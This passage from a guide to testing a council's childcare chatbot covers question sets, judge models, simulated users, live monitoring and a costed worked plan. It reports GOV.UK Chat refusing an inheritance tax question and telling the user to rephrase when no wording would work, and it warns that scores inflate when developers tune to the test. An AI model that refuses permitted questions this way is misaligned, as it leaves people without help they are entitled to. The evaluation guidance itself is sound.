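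It also helps to record what happens before the first message. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026), published three months after the launch, named helping people to ask their first question as the next priority, especially people with little experience of AI. Every automated test starts with an existing question, so it can't reveal that a parent looked at the empty box and didn't know what to ask.

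Real messages can contain personal details, so the team needs consent and a way to remove them. GOV.UK Chat rejects questions that contain an email address, phone number or card number in a common format. A filter like that would not catch a child's name or a description of a family's circumstances, so somebody would have to delete those by hand.

### Building the question set

Kucia and Gawlik point out that a chatbot can do well on synthetic questions and still fail on the few pages people need most, so the council should report its scores on authentic and synthetic questions separately. If it combined 1,000 synthetic questions with 80 from parents, a fall of 20 percentage points on the parents' questions would lower the combined score by only about 1.5 points.

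Each question should be labelled with the right kind of response: an answer, a clarifying question, a partial answer or a refusal. A test that counts only harmful replies will favour a chatbot that refuses too much. A writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax, and it wouldn't answer. On the third attempt, it told her to rephrase the question, but rephrasing didn't help. The chatbot is designed to avoid giving advice, so it may have been right not to recommend a plan, but telling someone to rephrase a question is unhelpful if no wording will work.

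The answer key also has to separate necessary details from useful ones. Which? asked about tax on rental income and got a correct reply that didn't mention that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. This omission could lead a landlord with high expenses to pay too much tax. But if the key required every detail in the guidance, the chatbot would have to write replies so long that few people would finish them. Early sessions with users can help a team decide which details people need to act.

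The developers shouldn't see all the questions. If they repeatedly adjust the chatbot until it passes the same 200, the score will rise faster than the quality of its answers to other questions. The council could set aside a quarter of the questions and use them only before a release.

### Comparing versions in simulation

Before using a judge model to compare versions, the team should measure the judge's errors on conversations from each version and correct the failure rates for those errors. The team can then run the same simulated users on every version.

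Microsoft's *Taming Complexity* (2025) describes how one team did this for a chatbot that managed changes to a customer's products. Microsoft also published a sample version that handles support tickets. Software turns one scenario template into hundreds of test cases by filling it with real business data. Microsoft recommends small test sets during development and large ones before major releases.

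Its sample tests also show how a simulation can produce misleading results. The simulated user ends each conversation by saying "the session is finished". The chatbot often took this as a request to start again and called the restart function. A real employee would probably close the window instead, so this fault came largely from the test.

The instructions also tell the simulated user never to correct the chatbot or point out mistakes. This makes it easier to see what the chatbot does without help, but a team needs other simulated users who do correct it to test whether it recovers afterward.

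Microsoft's overall reliability score also ignores extra actions. It averages the share of expected function calls that the chatbot made and the share of expected details that it supplied, so a chatbot that created the right ticket and also closed somebody else's would still score 100%. Separate scores do count extra actions, but they also penalised harmless ones, such as looking up a list of departments. A better check would list the allowed extra actions and fail the conversation if the chatbot takes any others.

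### Repeating part of the comparison with people

When a version scores better in simulation, the team should test it with people before releasing it. The test should include some tasks that simulated users nearly always complete, some that simulated users often fail and some that caused trouble in the early sessions. The last group matters because the tasks that are hard for people often differ from those that are hard for simulated users.

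The team randomly assigns each participant to a version, without saying which is newer, and compares how many people end with the right plan. If the team has several candidates, it can test the two that did best in simulation and one that did clearly worse. If people do equally well with all three, the simulator may be measuring something that doesn't matter to them.

The order can also change by chance. Suppose 70% of parents would succeed with the better version and 60% with the worse one. If 30 parents try each version, the worse one has about a one-in-four chance of tying or winning. A small test with people can reveal a large reversal and the reasons for it, but it can't settle which of two similar versions is better.

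### Monitoring live conversations

The government released GOV.UK Chat to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026, seven weeks before the official launch, to observe it in real conditions. In that time, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Performance matched that of the recent pilot. A quiet release limits the number of people who meet an unexpected fault, but early users may be more comfortable with technology than those who arrive later.

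Staff should read the conversations that software flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the council's chatbot has 1,500 conversations a month and the software flags 50. Staff read those 50 and a random 100 of the other 1,450. If 4 of the 100 are failures, the software probably missed about 58 in total (0.04 × 1,450). The true number could be between about 16 and 140, but even a rough estimate is more useful than assuming that unflagged conversations were fine.

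During the two GOV.UK Chat pilots, there were 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, and the Government Digital Service says its safeguards stopped them all. However, this count would leave out any attack that neither the safeguards nor the reviewers noticed. Planned attacks by a red team avoid this problem because the team knows how many it made.

DSIT says the GOV.UK Chat team keeps questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months. A record that long would let a council compare this August's questions about the September deadline with last August's.

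A change to the guidance is another reason to test, even if the chatbot itself hasn't changed. GOV.UK Chat's search index receives each page when someone publishes or updates the page. A council with a similar system could automatically rerun every question that depends on the changed page. The council should also have someone on duty who can switch the chatbot off or restore the previous version.

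The council has to contact parents later to find those who misread a correct reply or forgot what to do. With their permission, it could message them a week after the chat to ask whether they have their code. The mother who asked in mid-August would have replied that she was still waiting, and the council could have told her to apply before the 31st.

### Turning failures into repeatable tests

When a person finds a failure, the team should turn the conversation into a test by saving it and writing down what a good reply would have done. The team should then check that the old version of the chatbot fails the test and the repaired version passes. If the old version also passes, the test doesn't detect the failure.

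A repair should also work for similar questions. GOV.UK Chat covers hundreds of thousands of pages, so the Government Digital Service rules out fixes aimed at specific queries. After correcting the reply about £99,000, for example, a team should check whether the underlying fault remains by testing other amounts, other benefits with income limits and less precise wording such as "i'm getting a pay rise, do i lose it".

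The team then reruns the whole question set, because fixing one problem can cause others. For example, if a council shortened its chatbot's replies because parents found them too long, it would need to check that they were still correct. Shorter answers were less accurate in the Open Data Institute's tests.

Software can check for the causes of some user problems but can't detect the problems directly. It can check that a reply says "apply on GOV.UK, even if you have filled in your nursery's form", but testing with parents is the only way to find out whether they understand it. No automated test can show that a parent was too embarrassed to ask about something, though the council could add an anonymous option and see whether more people raise the subject.

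### A worked plan

Suppose the council wants to replace version A of its childcare chatbot with version B, which begins each reply with a direct answer. All the numbers here are invented. Staff time costs £40 an hour.

| Stage | Amount of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early sessions | 6 parents at £50 each and 18 hours of staff time | £1,020 |
| Writing and checking questions | 80 authentic and 120 synthetic, 20 hours | £800 |
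| Running the questions | 200 questions, 5 times each, on 2 versions, at 2p a reply | £40 |
| Simulated conversations | 40 scenarios, 10 times each, on 2 versions, at 50p each | £400 |
| Checking the judge | 300 of those conversations, 5 minutes each | £1,000 |
| Comparison with people | 60 parents at £40 each and 90 hours of staff time | £6,000 |
| Live monitoring for three months | 150 conversations a month, 5 minutes each | £1,500 |
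| Total | | £10,760 |

More than half of the money goes on testing with the 60 parents, while the 800 simulated conversations cost less than a twentieth of the total. If the council had to save money, it could test fewer parents, but it would then detect only very large differences. If it tested no parents, it would have no measure of whether people end up with the right plan.

Before the comparison, the council decides not to release B if clearly more parents leave with a wrong plan after using B than after using A, whatever the judge's score. Each of the 60 parents uses one version for two tasks, starting a new conversation for each task. The easy task is to find out how many free hours their child can get. The hard task, which two of the six parents in the early sessions got wrong, is to find out what they need to do for their child to have those hours in September.

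| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversations that the judge passed | 328 of 400 (82%) | 364 of 400 (91%) |
| Parents with the right answer, easy task | 27 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Parents with the right plan, hard task | 21 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The judge rates B higher, but parents do 33 percentage points worse with it on the hard task. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 10 to 57 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

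The recordings show that 14 of the 19 parents who failed with B read the first line of its answer, thought everything was settled and stopped. When parents ask about September, B usually begins, "Yes, you can get 30 free hours from September," and then explains correctly that they must apply on GOV.UK by 31 August and give the code to their nursery. These 14 parents made the same mistake as someone who reads only the opening "No" in GOV.UK Chat's reply about the winter fuel payment.

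Checking the judge against staff couldn't have prevented this, because the staff, like the judge, read every reply to the end and found it accurate and complete. Each of B's replies contained all the necessary points, so B passed the question set too.

The council follows its rule and keeps A. It doesn't average the results, because B's nine-point lead with the judge wouldn't make up for the parents who would lose a term of free hours. It also doesn't discard the judge, whose finding that B makes fewer false statements may still be correct.

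Instead, the council adds a rule for questions about what to do. If the parent has a deadline, the first sentence of the answer must give both the action and the date. Software applies this rule to the relevant simulated conversations the council has already saved, at almost no cost. A passes in 76% of them and B in 31%, so the new check puts A ahead of B, as the parents did.

The developers then write version C, which begins, "To get 30 free hours from September, apply on GOV.UK by 31 August." It passes the judge in 90% of simulated conversations and the new check in 94%. But the developers wrote C to satisfy that check, so the 94% is weak evidence that parents will understand it. The council spends another £3,000 to test C with 30 new parents, and 23 of them finish the hard task with the right plan.

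C's result is clearly better than B's 11 but not clearly better than A's 21, because the difference between A and C could be anywhere from about 16 points in A's favour to 29 in C's. The council has a reason to prefer C, since the judge found fewer faults in C's conversations, but not enough evidence to replace A everywhere at once. It gives C to a tenth of users at the start of July, asks them a week later whether they have applied, and keeps A ready in case too many say they are waiting for a code.
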